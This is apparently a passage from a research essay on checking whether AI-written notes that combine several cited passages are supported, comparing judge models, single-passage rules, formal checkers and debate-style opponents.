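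Experts often disagree about what a source supports. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two medical experts judged whether published reviews supported or contradicted statements from AI-written conclusions, and they gave the same verdict 69% of the time. Automatic checkers also disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two of them to 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were marked by both. Some of the errors that checkers reportedly miss may therefore be cases on which competent readers would disagree.

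### What the results mean for each view

In Liu and Zhao's spread-out cases, plausible passages led Qwen to accept most bad combinations, which gives little support to the view that a judge can supply the missing step. An opponent could make a large difference. When Liu and Zhao added a passage that explicitly refuted a note, Qwen accepted the note at most 1.4% of the time, and Gemma between 4% and 15%. The line about the inn in Scotland might work in the same way if an opponent found it. In a real debate, though, the other side could reply, which no one did in this test.

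The single-passage rule would avoid these bad combinations, but it would also exclude many supported notes. Of the 201 notes that Liu and Zhao found were supported by their cited passages, 39 (19%) needed several passages jointly. The share was 23% in one collection of conversations and 15% in the other. A strict rule would exclude all 39, although the writers had cited everything needed. The low error rates of agents that condensed one page suggest that the remaining claims would be more reliable.

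The evidence that every joining step needs its own check depends heavily on the model. When Gemma checked each assertion separately, including relations, it caught 98.7% of unsupported relations and kept 76.9% of valid joint notes. With Qwen, the same method caught less than half as many unsupported relations as judging the whole note did, and used about twice as much computation.

Some steps that combine passages can be checked without a language model's judgement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which takes figures from company filings and uses a logic program to check calculations based on them. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect financial claims, while the systems compared with it accepted between 6 and 92. A program like this can check that Acme's 40 engineers and 25 managers add up to 65 employees, but it must be told whether anyone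 is both.

None of these experiments tests how common obfuscated arguments are. The notes and claims were short enough for a checker to examine every part, so the failures came from errors that checkers overlooked. The experiments cannot show what would happen with hundreds of passages or with a flaw that an honest opponent could not locate.

A more informative experiment would test people and strong models on matched valid and invalid combinations, with and without an opponent who can search the sources. It would record whether they reached the right verdict and whether they identified the bad step. Liu and Zhao's families would be suitable, and MontageLie might be too. This test collection from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) contains summaries of books and television episodes in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is false.
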